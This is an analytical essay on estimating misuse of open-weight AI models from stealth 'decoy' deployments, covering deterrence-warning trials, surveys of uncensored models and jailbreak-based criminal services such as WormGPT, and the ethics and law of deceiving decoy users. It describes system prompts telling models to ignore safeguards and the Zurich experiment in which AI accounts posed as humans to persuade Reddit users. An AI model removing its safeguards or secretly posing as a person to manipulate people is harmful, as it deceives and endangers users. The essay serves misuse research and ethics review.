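When users alter a released model so that it no longer refuses, the number of harmful requests probably rises more than the number of people who make them. A person who asks the decoy for malware and gets a refusal already counts as having attempted misuse. After release, the same person may send fifty more requests because the altered model keeps answering. The share of people who attempt misuse rises only if some of them never asked the decoy because they expected it to refuse.

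Private retraining works in a similar way. A fraud group could train the model on its own most successful emails, which would improve its messages without adding to the number of fraudsters. This may still be uncommon, since Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) described fine-tuning by criminals as more of an ambition than a practice.

Tools let a model act as well as answer, for example by running code or reading files. Programmers already connect tools to stealth models, so open release changes little if the decoy was a stealth model, but more if it was a plain chat page.

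The cost of computing could instead lower the rate. The decoy was free, but a large model won't fit on a home computer, and renting a suitable machine costs money. This should put off people who would have typed something harmful out of curiosity, and have less effect on people who make money from misuse. The rate could therefore fall while the remaining misusers are, on average, more serious. Access is not expensive, however, as 10a Labs notes that Venice.ai sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

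After open release, the model's users will include customers of companies that build it into ordinary products. These customers could outnumber all other users and lower the overall misuse rate. The model will also reach people who refused to use a hosted service, and their misuse rate is unknown.

### Decoy websites and the effect of being watched

The best evidence on how monitoring changes behaviour comes from criminology. Researchers in Australia built a working bodybuilding website called GetFit and placed advertisements for fake pornography sites on it. A computer randomly sent visitors who clicked an advertisement either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a warning. The researchers recorded who clicked "enter". The visitors did not know they were in a study.

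*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial that comes closest to testing a monitoring notice. The researchers used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, meaning pornography with adults who look younger, as a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They recruited through social media advertisements aimed at Australian men aged 18 to 30, and took 16 months to collect 419 participants. Of the 100 who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the advertised site. Another 81 saw a message that first said the women might look under age and then warned, "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users." About half of them tried to enter.

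With groups this small, the true drop could be anything from under 10 to over 35 percentage points. More participants also left than in the unwarned group when messages said the material might harm the women shown or the viewer, with no mention of police, though the police and legal warnings worked best. So part of the drop probably came from the interruption itself or the reminder about the women's age, rather than from fear of being watched. A message that interrupted people without warning them of anything would have helped to separate these effects.

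In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a later trial on the same website, with 528 participants. A fake advertisement offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Their social media advertisements targeted men aged 18 to 22, but about a third of the website's visitors came through search engines. Over seven months, visitors came from 28,902 internet addresses, and fewer than 2% of them clicked on the fake advertisement. Of the 102 participants who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the fake site. Of the 177 who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, 43% tried. Of the 249 who also saw a short animation of a man being arrested for it, 38% tried, but the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

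These warnings cited the law and did not mention monitoring. The participants were probably young men, judging by the advertising, but the researchers recorded only their internet addresses. Clicking "enter" is also a much less serious act than uploading a picture, and some participants may just have been curious about the site.

In 2024, the group published another trial, which used "barely legal" material. According to *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), messages that pointed people to confidential therapy and the threatening messages turned away similar shares of people. This also suggests that fear of detection is only part of the explanation.

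### Warnings on real search engines

Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran a much larger study themselves, as part of a project led by the Finnish organisation Protect Children. It took place on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. The researchers recruited nobody and simply included every search on the site over 140 days in 2025. Of 19.6 million searches, 3.1 million contained a term on Ahmia's list of words linked to child sexual abuse material. Each of these searches returned a warning and a link to an anonymous self-help programme. (The list includes words as general as "porn", so the resulting 16% is not the share of searches for abuse material.)

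For the first 70 days, everyone saw Ahmia's existing warning. For the next 70 days, the site rotated among eight new messages and a neutral one, and on every tenth day it chose among them at random. The share of warnings that led to a click on a help link rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. But the share of searches with banned terms did not detectably change, and it was no lower on days when the message mentioned arrest than on days with the neutral message.

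One explanation is that Tor users don't believe anyone can trace them. If so, a monitoring notice affects only people who think the observer can identify them, and a decoy that asks for no account might deter few misusers by disclosing that it keeps logs. However, the study compared warnings only with one another, not with showing no warning, so it can't rule out that warnings on Ahmia deter some users. Ahmia also counts searches without linking them to people, so if some users stopped after a warning and others searched more, the total wouldn't show it.

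Google has tested a new warning on users who have less reason to feel anonymous. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of search sessions from January to May 2025 in which someone had searched for child sexual abuse material. In 11 regions, Google replaced a message about how to report the material with one about the consequences of seeking it and where to get help. Compared with the old message, the new one reduced further searches for the material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. This is far less than the 17 to 23 points in the Australian trials, but Google's users already saw a message before the change.

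People who commit serious offences may be the least responsive to warnings. Most offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* said they had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one said they ignored it. This is weak evidence because the offenders were interviewed after their arrest, and anyone who had stopped at a warning would be unlikely to be in the sample.

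### What the trials imply for a decoy

In the Australian trials, the legal and police warnings reduced the share of people who tried to enter by 28% to 37%. If a notice about logging had the same effect on chatbot misuse, a decoy that displayed one and recorded a misuse rate of 0.1% would have recorded about 0.14% to 0.16% without it. A notice of monitoring can therefore change the behaviour the developer is trying to measure, which is the main scientific argument for hiding a decoy's purpose.

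An error of a half in the measured rate is small compared with the errors that selection bias or a slightly misjudged specificity can cause. A developer that goes to great lengths to hide its purpose but recruits only programmers has probably fixed a smaller problem than the one it leaves in place.

Users of a stealth model also know that a company may keep what they write, even when the model's purpose is hidden. The trials compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't, but both groups were using somebody else's website. An open release lets people run the model on their own computers. No trial has measured the effect of that change, which could alter behaviour more than any notice does.

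The results may not transfer to AI use at all. The Australian warnings filled the screen at the moment of decision, whereas a chatbot's logging notice is usually in the terms that people accept once and forget. The warnings also mentioned crime or the police, and a notice that "the provider logs prompts" is much milder. The participants were mostly young men who had clicked on a pornography advertisement on impulse. Someone who writes scam messages for a living has a stronger motive and more time to think about the risk, so a notice might not affect them, or might make them leave immediately.

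Someone who leaves the decoy can still misuse another model. The trials counted a participant who didn't enter as a success, even if he found similar pornography elsewhere a minute later. That interruption may have some value for crime prevention. But to forecast misuse after an open release, the developer needs to count people who avoid the decoy because of its notice and later download the weights.

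### What outsiders can see after release

Once people run a model privately, outsiders can only study the traces they leave in public. The largest survey of such traces is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 publicly accessible servers running Ollama. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, while 36% of all the servers appeared in the scans only once. More than 48% advertised that their models could use tools.

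Some servers also revealed their system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. At least 201 servers, about 0.11% of the total, used a standard template with instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this count a lower bound because it includes only visible prompts.

A Reuters report by Vicens, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, gives a much higher figure from the same project, 7.5%, which SentinelLABS's own account does not include. According to Vicens, the researchers could see the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts "could potentially enable harmful activity". The figure therefore does not mean that 7.5% of open models, or of exposed servers, are harmful. The share of all observed models with such prompts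 could range from about 1.9%, if none of the hidden prompts were of this kind, to about 77%, if all of them were.

The 0.11% and 7.5% figures describe how people set up models, not what anyone asked the models to do, so neither is a misuse rate. A model without safeguards has legal uses. The figures can also miss misuse, since a fraudster can use a model with no system prompt and an abliterated model needs no template. The units are servers and models, so the figures don't show how many people are involved. Some of the servers may have been decoys, since GreyNoise was running its imitations of Ollama during part of the same period.

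Exposed servers are also unusual. Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so the scan missed everyone who left that setting alone, as careful misusers have good reason to do.

Counts of altered models have similar limits. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for generating malware. That 25% doesn't apply to open models in general, because the sample included only applications linked to uncensored models. It also doesn't measure how much use is malicious, since an application may have one user or thousands. A language model classified the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against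 human labels.

Download counts can be even more misleading. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. Its developer released it without safeguards, as a base for others to build on, so there were none to remove. Most people who downloaded it probably had ordinary purposes, so its download count is weak evidence of misuse.

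### Criminal services and open models

Misuse also takes time to organise. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied services that sell AI help to criminals. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for the period from the end of November 2022 to October 2023 and identified 14 services. The earliest with a known date appeared in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT launched, and most of the others followed in July and August. Many charged around $100 a month, mainly for malicious code and phishing emails. One, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months.

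A decoy that ran for two weeks in December 2022 would have recorded none of this. Knowing how many people later downloaded a model would not have helped much either, since one seller can serve many customers. Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an erotic chat service, Muah.AI, that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. If a fraud service of that size ran on one copy of an open model, it would count as one user if the developer had defined its rate by operators, or as 14,000 if by the people who type the requests.

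Some of the 2023 services used uncensored open models, but others added a jailbreak to their customers' requests and passed them to commercial models, most often OpenAI's. Some sellers were frauds. The researchers paid for three services, including WormGPT, and never received access.

Later evidence shows the same mixture. Rapid7 (2026) reports that by early 2026 many services sold subscriptions and private support, usually built on jailbreaks, commercial models or retrained open models. Check Point Research found growing interest in models that criminals run themselves, but also complaints that these models performed worse than commercial ones.

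Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, are more sceptical still. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Most of the adoption they found was of mainstream AI products, and it helped people who were already skilled. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts already existed. The clearest changes were in areas criminals had already automated, such as social media bots and search-result manipulation. Forum posts show only what criminals choose to discuss, and the study leaves out governments and organised crime groups. It is still a useful check on claims from security companies, which have products to sell.

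If criminals prefer hosted models because they work better, many hackers who would try a decoy might never use the open weights, and carry-over for cybercrime could be below one. This may already be changing, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in the summer of 2026, after these studies, and stronger open models remove the main complaint, that open models don't work as well.

By contrast, a hosted decoy would probably record far too little of the misuse that involves sexual images of children. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making such images with AI. People who make these images have strong reasons to avoid a company's servers, and they can run the models on ordinary home equipment. It would therefore be a mistake to use a single carry-over factor, or a single correction for selection bias, for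 all kinds of misuse.

### Lower bound, upper bound or neither

A decoy's misuse rate is a lower bound on the rate after release for the same group of people with the same access to the model. Once nobody is watching and users can remove the refusals, misuse by that group presumably becomes more common. The rate in the whole population could still be lower than the decoy's, because the denominator changes as well.

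Suppose ten of a decoy's 10,000 users attempt misuse, a rate of 0.1%. If a million people use the model after release, many of them through office software, and 500 attempt misuse, the rate falls to 0.05%. The decoy's estimate was then twice the real rate, even though there are 50 times as many misusers. If the model instead attracts only 20,000 enthusiasts and 100 of them attempt misuse, the rate rises to 0.5%, five times the decoy's estimate.

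Without further evidence, the overall misuse rate measured on the decoy is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the rate after open release. It may be too high for misuse that people try out of curiosity, since few of them will rent a machine to try it again. But it leaves out people who stayed away from the decoy because somebody else ran it, and they may misuse the model once they can run it themselves.

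A developer can make more defensible claims about particular kinds of misuse. For illegal images, where users fear detection and the equipment is cheap, the decoy's rate seems likely to be a lower bound. For one-off shocking questions, the rate is more likely to be too high. For malware and fraud, the direction of the error depends on how the model compares with the best hosted alternatives, which can change within months.

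The developer should also say how much uncertainty carry-over adds. If it believes the rate after release could be from a third of the decoy's rate to five times that rate, an estimate of 0.1% becomes a range from about 0.03% to 0.5%. No study supports those limits, but leaving carry-over out would mean assuming that the two rates are equal, which no study supports either.

### Follow-up that would test the estimate

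A fair test requires the developer to publish a prediction before the release and to specify in it which kinds of misuse count and what unit they are counted in. Otherwise, almost any later evidence could seem to fit the prediction.

The most direct follow-up would be for the developer to ask companies that host open models for paying customers to apply its classifier and counting rules and publish only the totals. These companies can see requests to the same weights. Their totals would show how misuse differs among a new group of users, which is part of what n describes in the formula, but not how people behave when unobserved, since the hosting companies also observe them.

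To learn how observation affects misuse, a developer could vary how often the decoy reminds users that it logs their requests. The developer could randomly assign users to see a notice only at sign-up, at the start of every conversation, or before every request. If attempted misuse fell steadily as the reminders became more frequent, the developer would have some basis for estimating how much it would rise with no observer. This would still be an extrapolation, because even the users who saw the fewest reminders would be using a hosted model that logs their requests.

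To track private use, the developer would have to rely on public traces, such as uncensored copies, malicious applications and advertisements on criminal forums. It could collect these after one, three, six and twelve months, since criminal services took several months to appear in 2023. It would also need a measure of ordinary popularity to compare the traces with. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads from Hugging Face and counts the models derived from each release. It leaves out copies that were only converted to run on home computers. That makes sense for measuring new development, but those copies matter a lot for measuring misuse, because 10a Labs found more than two of them for every original uncensored model.

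Traces could show whether decoys rank models correctly, even though they can't reveal the true misuse rate. A developer, or a group of developers working together, would run the same decoy before each of several releases and later check whether the models with higher decoy rates left more malicious traces relative to their popularity. The two rankings would match perfectly by luck one time in six with three models, and one time in 120 with five. A good match would support using a decoy to decide which of two models needs more caution, even if the rates themselves were wrong.

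This test could start before any new release. A developer could offer already-open models under code names, measure misuse in the usual way, and compare the results with the traces of misuse those models have left since publication. There would be no secret weights to leak, and no release decision would depend on the result. Users might recognise an old model, and its misusers may already have their own copies, so the decoy would probably attract fewer misusers than it would have before the release. Still, if the decoy results and the traces ranked the models very differently, that would be a good reason to doubt the method before anyone relied on it.

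## Deception and consent

A developer that tries the method on an already open model puts no secret weights at risk, but it still deceives the people who use the decoy. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the developer hides, from whom, and what it does with users' conversations.

In a simple design, a developer invents a company and offers an unreleased model on a free chat page for four weeks. Its advertisements promise an "unrestricted" model that requires no account. The developer stores every conversation and counts the people who attempt misuse, but the page mentions neither the study nor the logging. If ten of 10,000 visitors attempt misuse, the developer has also deceived 9,990 people who did nothing wrong.

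### Four acts to judge separately

This design hides the operator, the study and the recording from users, and it also invites misuse. A developer could drop any one of these four elements and keep the others.

An invented company name does users little harm until something goes wrong. Then someone who wants a conversation deleted, or whose conversation leaks, has nobody to contact. The developer can keep its brand out of the advertisements, so that its reputation doesn't affect who uses the service, and still name a responsible company and a contact in the terms. Some users will look the company up and tell others, but they won't learn from its name that it is counting misuse. Full anonymity therefore adds little to the measurement and is hard to justify.

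Hiding the study from users is the easiest act to defend, provided they know that the operator keeps and reads what they write. They have then accepted the main risk to themselves and are unaware only of what the operator hopes to learn.

Hiding the recording is much worse, because people decide what to type partly by who might read it. If the page doesn't mention logs, its meaning is ambiguous, since many users assume that a chat service keeps them. But promising privacy while keeping logs misleads users about the main risk they are taking. Hiding the recording is probably also the deception that helps the measurement most, because the warning trials suggest that a notice can deter some misuse, but nearly all the people it harms are innocent.

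Inviting misuse isn't deception if the model really is unrestricted, but the advertisement may cause misuse that would not otherwise have happened. Two studies of online scams made contact with scammers in different ways. *ScamChatBot* (2024) describes a system that posted on X every 15 minutes, pretending to be someone locked out of an account, to attract people who run fake support services. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, in which a language model plays the victim in long-running scams built on friendship or romance. CHATTERBOX gives its invented people some ordinary social media activity and waits for scammers to write first.

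Even the more active system only imitated victims whom scammers were already looking for. An advertisement for an unrestricted model can reach a bored teenager who had no plans to misuse one. It also attracts misusers more than other people, which biases the estimate. Both are good reasons for the developer to leave out the word "unrestricted".

### What the ethics texts require

The Belmont Report, written by a US national commission in 1979, is the basis of most American research ethics. It allows researchers to withhold information from participants only if this is truly necessary for the study, no hidden risk is more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate and share the results with them. Researchers may never hide a risk to get people to take part. They must also distinguish cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from cases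 where it would only be inconvenient.

The Belmont Report also requires truthful answers to direct questions about the research, and users of a decoy can put those questions to the model itself. If a user types "Is this a study?", a developer who has instructed the model to deny it has broken the rule. The model would have to answer truthfully or send the user to a page that does, and some users would post the answer online.

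*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts these principles to computing research. It asks researchers to consider everyone a study might harm, including people who never take part, such as the victim of malware that a decoy helped to write. It accepts that studies of crime often involve deception, and that researchers may relatively often ask ethics boards to waive both consent and later notification. But researchers must weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, not to themselves, so the developer's commercial interest in releasing the model doesn't count.

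The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. In the four-week decoy, they would have to explain it by the end of the fourth week, not after the release. The code also lets psychologists skip consent for some observational and archival research, but only if disclosure of the data would not expose participants to harms such as criminal liability, or if laws or institutional rules permit skipping it. A log of attempted crimes could create such liability. APA's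 *Ethics Committee Presents* describes an ongoing revision of the code, so these rules may change.

The US conditions for waiving consent are in the Common Rule, a federal regulation titled *Protection of Human Subjects*. An ethics board may waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations
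- the researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver
- any identifiable private information has to be in identifiable form for the research to work
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare
- participants will get additional information afterwards, whenever appropriate

Guidance from two institutions shows how strictly boards can read these conditions. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia explains that "practicably" refers to doing the research, not to getting consent, so it isn't enough that asking 10,000 strangers for consent would be difficult. Virginia Tech does not allow deception in a study that exceeds minimal risk overall, even when the deception itself is harmless. A decoy that gives real help with dangerous requests could fail this test even if its cover story is mild.

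Applied to the four-week design, the tests give roughly these results. The verdicts are judgements, and a board might reach others.

| Requirement | The design as described | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment is necessary | Unproven | A trial of how much a notice changes the misuse rate |
| Users face only minimal risk | Probably fails, since a leak could expose sexual, medical or criminal details | Removing names and addresses, and deleting harmless text early |
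| The study needs identifiable data | Fails, because it only needs to link each user's requests | A random code for each user |
| Users keep their rights | Fails, because they can't find the operator or ask for deletion | A named contact and a deletion code |
| Users get an explanation | Fails, because there is no plan for one | A notice on the same page when the trial ends |
| The burden falls fairly | Doubtful, because a free service attracts people who can't pay for another | Advertising to a wider public |

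The need for deception is the hardest requirement to establish, because *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a great deal of sensitive material with consent. It recorded one popular jailbreak prompt 3,903 times. Telling people that their chats are collected evidently does not stop them from revealing sensitive things. But of the messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 89% were classed as sexual, so this is weak evidence about people planning fraud or writing malware, who have more to fear from being logged.

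An ethics board may never review the design of a decoy deployment. The Common Rule covers research that the US government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, which leaves out most private developers. A developer could also argue that it is only monitoring its own product. The Belmont Report has a good answer, which is that any activity with an element of research should undergo review. A trial designed to predict how a whole population will behave clearly has that element. But this is an ethical argument, and it doesn't oblige a private company to seek review.

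### The case for deception

Disclosure can distort the measurement, because a notice may deter some of the people who would have attempted misuse. Selection bias and imperfect classifiers cause larger errors, as opponents of nondisclosure can point out, but those errors don't justify accepting another that the developer knows how to reduce.

The public interest is also large. A developer can't undo an open release, so a few weeks of mild deception might be justified if it leads to a better decision. In an earlier example, though, reasonable doubts about who avoids the decoy widened an estimate to between 0.05% and 7.4%, and deceiving thousands of people for such a vague answer is hard to defend. Supporters can answer that nobody will learn how to narrow the range without running some trials, but that argument supports one small pilot better than it supports routine use.

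A third argument is that someone who breaks into a stranger's server has little right to be told that the owner is watching. This argument is fairly strong for a decoy that looks like a server left open by accident, though an innocent programmer's session can still reach it through a middleman. It doesn't work for a public chat page, because the developer has invited everyone who comes.

Even wrongdoers may deserve some protection. Spokoyny and colleagues point out that many of the people who run such scams are trafficking victims whom criminal groups force to work.

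### The case against it

Most users of a decoy are innocent, and deception takes away their chance to decide whether to take part. The developer can't leave them out, because to calculate a misuse rate it needs to know how many people used the model harmlessly. Supporters of deception can reply that these people lose very little, since they get a free model and nobody tries to identify them.

The developer doesn't need to keep everything users wrote. It could delete most of the harmless conversations once a classifier has processed them, and keep a random sample for reviewers. This protects privacy but makes the measurement somewhat less accurate.

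Prompts can be intimate without being misuse. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who rewrote the same story in more than 30 conversations, and they compare much of the fiction in the collection to personal fantasy. People also paste in other people's emails, medical notes and legal papers. Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in nearly half of the translation requests they studied. When a user pastes someone else's letter into a chatbot, that person hasn't consented, even if the user has fully consented.

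Companies already keep and scan conversations with their chatbots, and this is the usual defense of decoys that do the same. But chatbot users can find out which company runs the service, read its policy and often ask it to delete their conversations. The comparison therefore supports a decoy that names its operator and discloses its logging much better than it supports a secret one.

Secret trials could damage trust in AI services. No study appears to have measured this effect, and a single trial might do little damage. But if developers used decoys regularly, people would start to suspect every free model. Experimental economists generally avoid deception because it makes future participants doubt what researchers tell them. Suspicion would also make the method less reliable, because the most careful misusers would be the first to stay away.

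### Zurich and CHATTERBOX

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows how the case for deception can fail. From November 2024 to March 2025, they tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

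The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told members in April 2025. The researchers said secrecy was necessary to test an important social question realistically, and that they had read every comment before posting it. A university ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, Reddit announced legal demands, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

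It was doubtful from the start that the deception was necessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with material from the same forum without experimenting on its members. The researchers read every comment before posting it, but this did not protect people who thought they were confiding in another survivor.

A decoy deployment is milder in one important way, because its users know they are talking to an AI and nobody is trying to change their opinions. But a developer would justify it with the same appeals to realism and social value, and it would collect more private material. Exposure could also make the results unreliable. If someone revealed the decoy in the second week, the visitors in the last two weeks would be a different and much warier group.

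CHATTERBOX deceived people too, but its researchers limited whom they deceived and for how long. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 accounts contacted its 37 invented people, and the system talked to 568 of those accounts. A human approved the first ten interactions with each account, and the team ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. If the other person stopped writing, CHATTERBOX stopped too. The team removed contact details from the transcripts and did not try to identify anyone. The university's review board waived consent, approved the deception and judged the risk to participants minimal.

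A developer could copy the board review, the removal of contact details and the rule against identifying people, but not the early screening. CHATTERBOX dropped innocent people at that stage, and a decoy has to count them to calculate a misuse rate. The board's approval therefore doesn't show that a decoy chat page could get the same waiver.

Scammers asked CHATTERBOX's invented people whether they were real, and a truthful answer would have defeated the system's purpose, which was to keep the scammers convinced that they were talking to real people. The public interest in studying scammers may justify this deception, but it is harder to justify deceiving someone who came for homework help and asks who reads the chat.

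### Forms of consent

WildChat's two-step agreement is the most open of the available forms of consent. A first screen told users that the operator might collect their messages and technical details, use them for research and product development, and share or publish them. A pop-up then asked them to confirm "I agree that my data may be published or shared." Users had to accept both before they could use the chatbot. A developer could use almost the same procedure without disclosing that it mainly wanted to study misuse, since "research" covers that purpose in general terms.

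Even this consent has weaknesses. *The Menlo Report* warns against offering better service in return for consent or withholding service from people who refuse. WildChat did withhold access from those who refused, although they could use other chatbots. Consent also has to cover what happens to the data later. Gupta and colleagues have released WildChat's fiction-related conversations as a labelled set, with a website where anyone can browse them. Users had agreed to publication, but someone who tried the chatbot in 2023 may not have pictured their conversations being used this way.

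A logging clause in the terms of service is weaker. It gives notice to the few people who read it, but the Common Rule requires consent to begin with a short, clear account of the facts that matter most to the decision. A sentence deep in a contract does not provide this. *The Menlo Report* lets boards take terms of service into account, but it doesn't accept consent to one purpose as consent to another. So a user who agreed that a company may "improve the model" has not agreed to take part in a study of crime. The notices for the stealth models have this problem.

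Users can agree in advance to possible deception. They then know that they are in a study and that the researchers won't reveal some of its features until the end. The Belmont Report considers this sufficient in many cases. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* advises researchers to give such a warning whenever possible, though a board can waive it. The Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments allows deception only if participants have agreed to it in advance. This form of consent seems to suit a decoy best. Users know about the logs and the study, but not its focus on misuse. The main drawback is that the word "study" may put off some misusers, and nobody appears to have tested how many.

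The developer can add debriefing to any of these, but it is difficult without accounts because the developer cannot contact users. It could give each user a random code at the start. After the trial, a notice on the page could explain what the trial measured and let users delete their conversations with their codes, though many would never return to see it.

Letting users withdraw their data biases the measured misuse rate downward, because misusers have the most reason to withdraw. If ten of 10,000 users were misusers and only five people withdrew, all of them misusers, the measured rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. The developer could calculate the totals before the debriefing and then delete the text of anyone who withdraws. It should tell users that it will keep the anonymous totals, because some will think that withdrawing also removes them from the count.

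### The law

EU data protection law almost certainly rules out the four-week design for users in Europe. Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who collects personal data directly from people to tell them, when collecting it, who is responsible for the data and what it is for. This applies to foreign developers that offer a service to people in the EU, even if the service is free. The regulation has a research exception for data obtained from other sources, but Article 13 as adopted has no such exception for data collected directly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding one for scientific research.

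A developer could probably comply by naming itself and describing the purpose as research into how people use the model, including misuse. It would also need to meet stricter rules for data about health, sex life and criminal offences, all of which would appear in the logs. European companies couldn't lawfully send personal data to an anonymous processor, because they need a contract with a named one first, as The Next Web pointed out about Ox Alpha.

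The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web. One requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A decoy page that openly offers a chatbot meets this duty even if it hides the study, but an AI that poses as a human, as in Zurich, would not.

The Act also has rules for testing AI in real-world conditions, including informed consent from participants. As adopted in 2024, the Act set the same starting date for these rules. They cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so they usually don't apply to a general chatbot. But the Act's exemption for research before a product reaches the market doesn't cover real-world testing, so a developer can't rely on it for a public decoy.

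In the United States, a false promise such as "we keep no logs" could count as a deceptive practice under consumer protection law. An ethics board's approval would offer researchers little protection. *The Menlo Report* warns that a waiver of consent may leave them liable under privacy laws that require consent.

Entrapment requires the involvement of the police or another state body, so a private developer acting alone can't entrap anyone in the legal sense. In US federal law, entrapment is a defence if the government induced someone to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for ordering child pornography because government agents had spent more than two years sending him letters from invented organisations. English courts can stop a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary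 opportunity to commit the crime. If the police helped design a decoy deployment or asked for the names of people who used it, advertising the model as "unrestricted" could support an entrapment claim.

The developer may also have to report what it finds. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to attempts to lure minors into sexual activity. Services don't have to search for such cases, but a developer that classifies every conversation will find some. Other countries go further. Germany, for example, punishes people who know of a planned murder and fail to report it in time.

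These duties conflict with a promise never to identify anyone, so the notice to users should state the exceptions. The developer should also decide before the trial who will handle an urgent case, because a reviewer who reads a credible threat three weeks after someone typed it may be too late to help.

### What the decoy may answer

Giving users real help is the most realistic way for a decoy to respond, but also the most dangerous. Permiso's decoy, for example, wrote sexual role-play on a large scale until Amazon blocked it. A developer can argue that people could get the same answers from an existing abliterated model. That argument is fairly good for explicit stories about adults or advertising spam, where one more source makes little difference. It is poor for weapons or working malware, especially if the new model is more capable than anything already available, and the developer is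 running the trial because it doesn't yet know how dangerous the release would be.

Prichard and colleagues counted attempts to enter a fake pornography site without giving anyone illegal material. Visitors who clicked "enter" waited five seconds and then saw an apology for routine maintenance. By then, the researchers had their data. A chatbot could show a similar error after a clearly harmful request. This would work once or twice per person, but people would soon notice that the "maintenance" always followed certain questions.

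False instructions for making a chemical could injure the person who follows them or a neighbour. In the earlier example, only nine of the 109 people the classifier flagged were misusers, so giving false answers to everyone flagged would also mislead about eleven harmless people for every misuser. Some of those harmless people would be security professionals who needed working code.

Human review before sending is not practical either. *The Imitation Game* (2025), a study of chatbots that talk to the operators of video sex chat scams, checked every AI message before sending it. This is possible with scammers, who expect a human to take a while to reply. A decoy that received 300,000 requests would need 2,500 hours of review at 30 seconds per reply, and users would wonder why an AI model was so slow to respond.

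Refusals do little to distort a misuse rate counted per person, because someone who asks for malware counts whatever the model answers. But when the model refuses, the developer doesn't learn what that person would have done with the code. The rate also misses people who test the model with a mild question, get a refusal and leave before they ask for what they really want.

Refusals do not prevent all harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the ordinary commercial models used in WildChat produced flagged material in 16% to 71% of replies to the seven most common jailbreak prompts, depending on the prompt. A developer would therefore need separate filters for the most dangerous subjects and someone on duty who can shut the service down.

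A reasonable compromise is to vary the decoy's answers by the severity of the request. The decoy would always refuse requests about weapons, child abuse, attacks on named targets and working malware. It could answer milder requests, such as explicit fiction about adults, if existing open models already answer them freely. The developer would then learn something about how refusals affect behaviour, but only for mild misuse. People who want a weapon may react to a refusal differently from people who want an erotic story.

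## What red-teaming and simulated deployment measure instead

A decoy that refuses dangerous requests can count attempts at misuse, but it can't show how many would have succeeded. Red-teaming can show how often attempts succeed. Because the testers write all the harmful requests themselves, it can't show how many attempts there will be.

### Multiplying attempts by successes

To forecast harm, a developer needs both figures:

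harmful successes = users × attempt rate × success rate per attempt

The attempt rate here is the share of users who attempt misuse, and the formula assumes each of them tries once. Suppose a million people use a model after its open release, and 30% of misuse attempts succeed. An attempt rate of 0.01% would then mean 100 attempts and 30 successes, while a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 attempts and 3,000 successes. The table also includes a lower and a higher success rate.

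| Attempt rate | 10% succeed | 30% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

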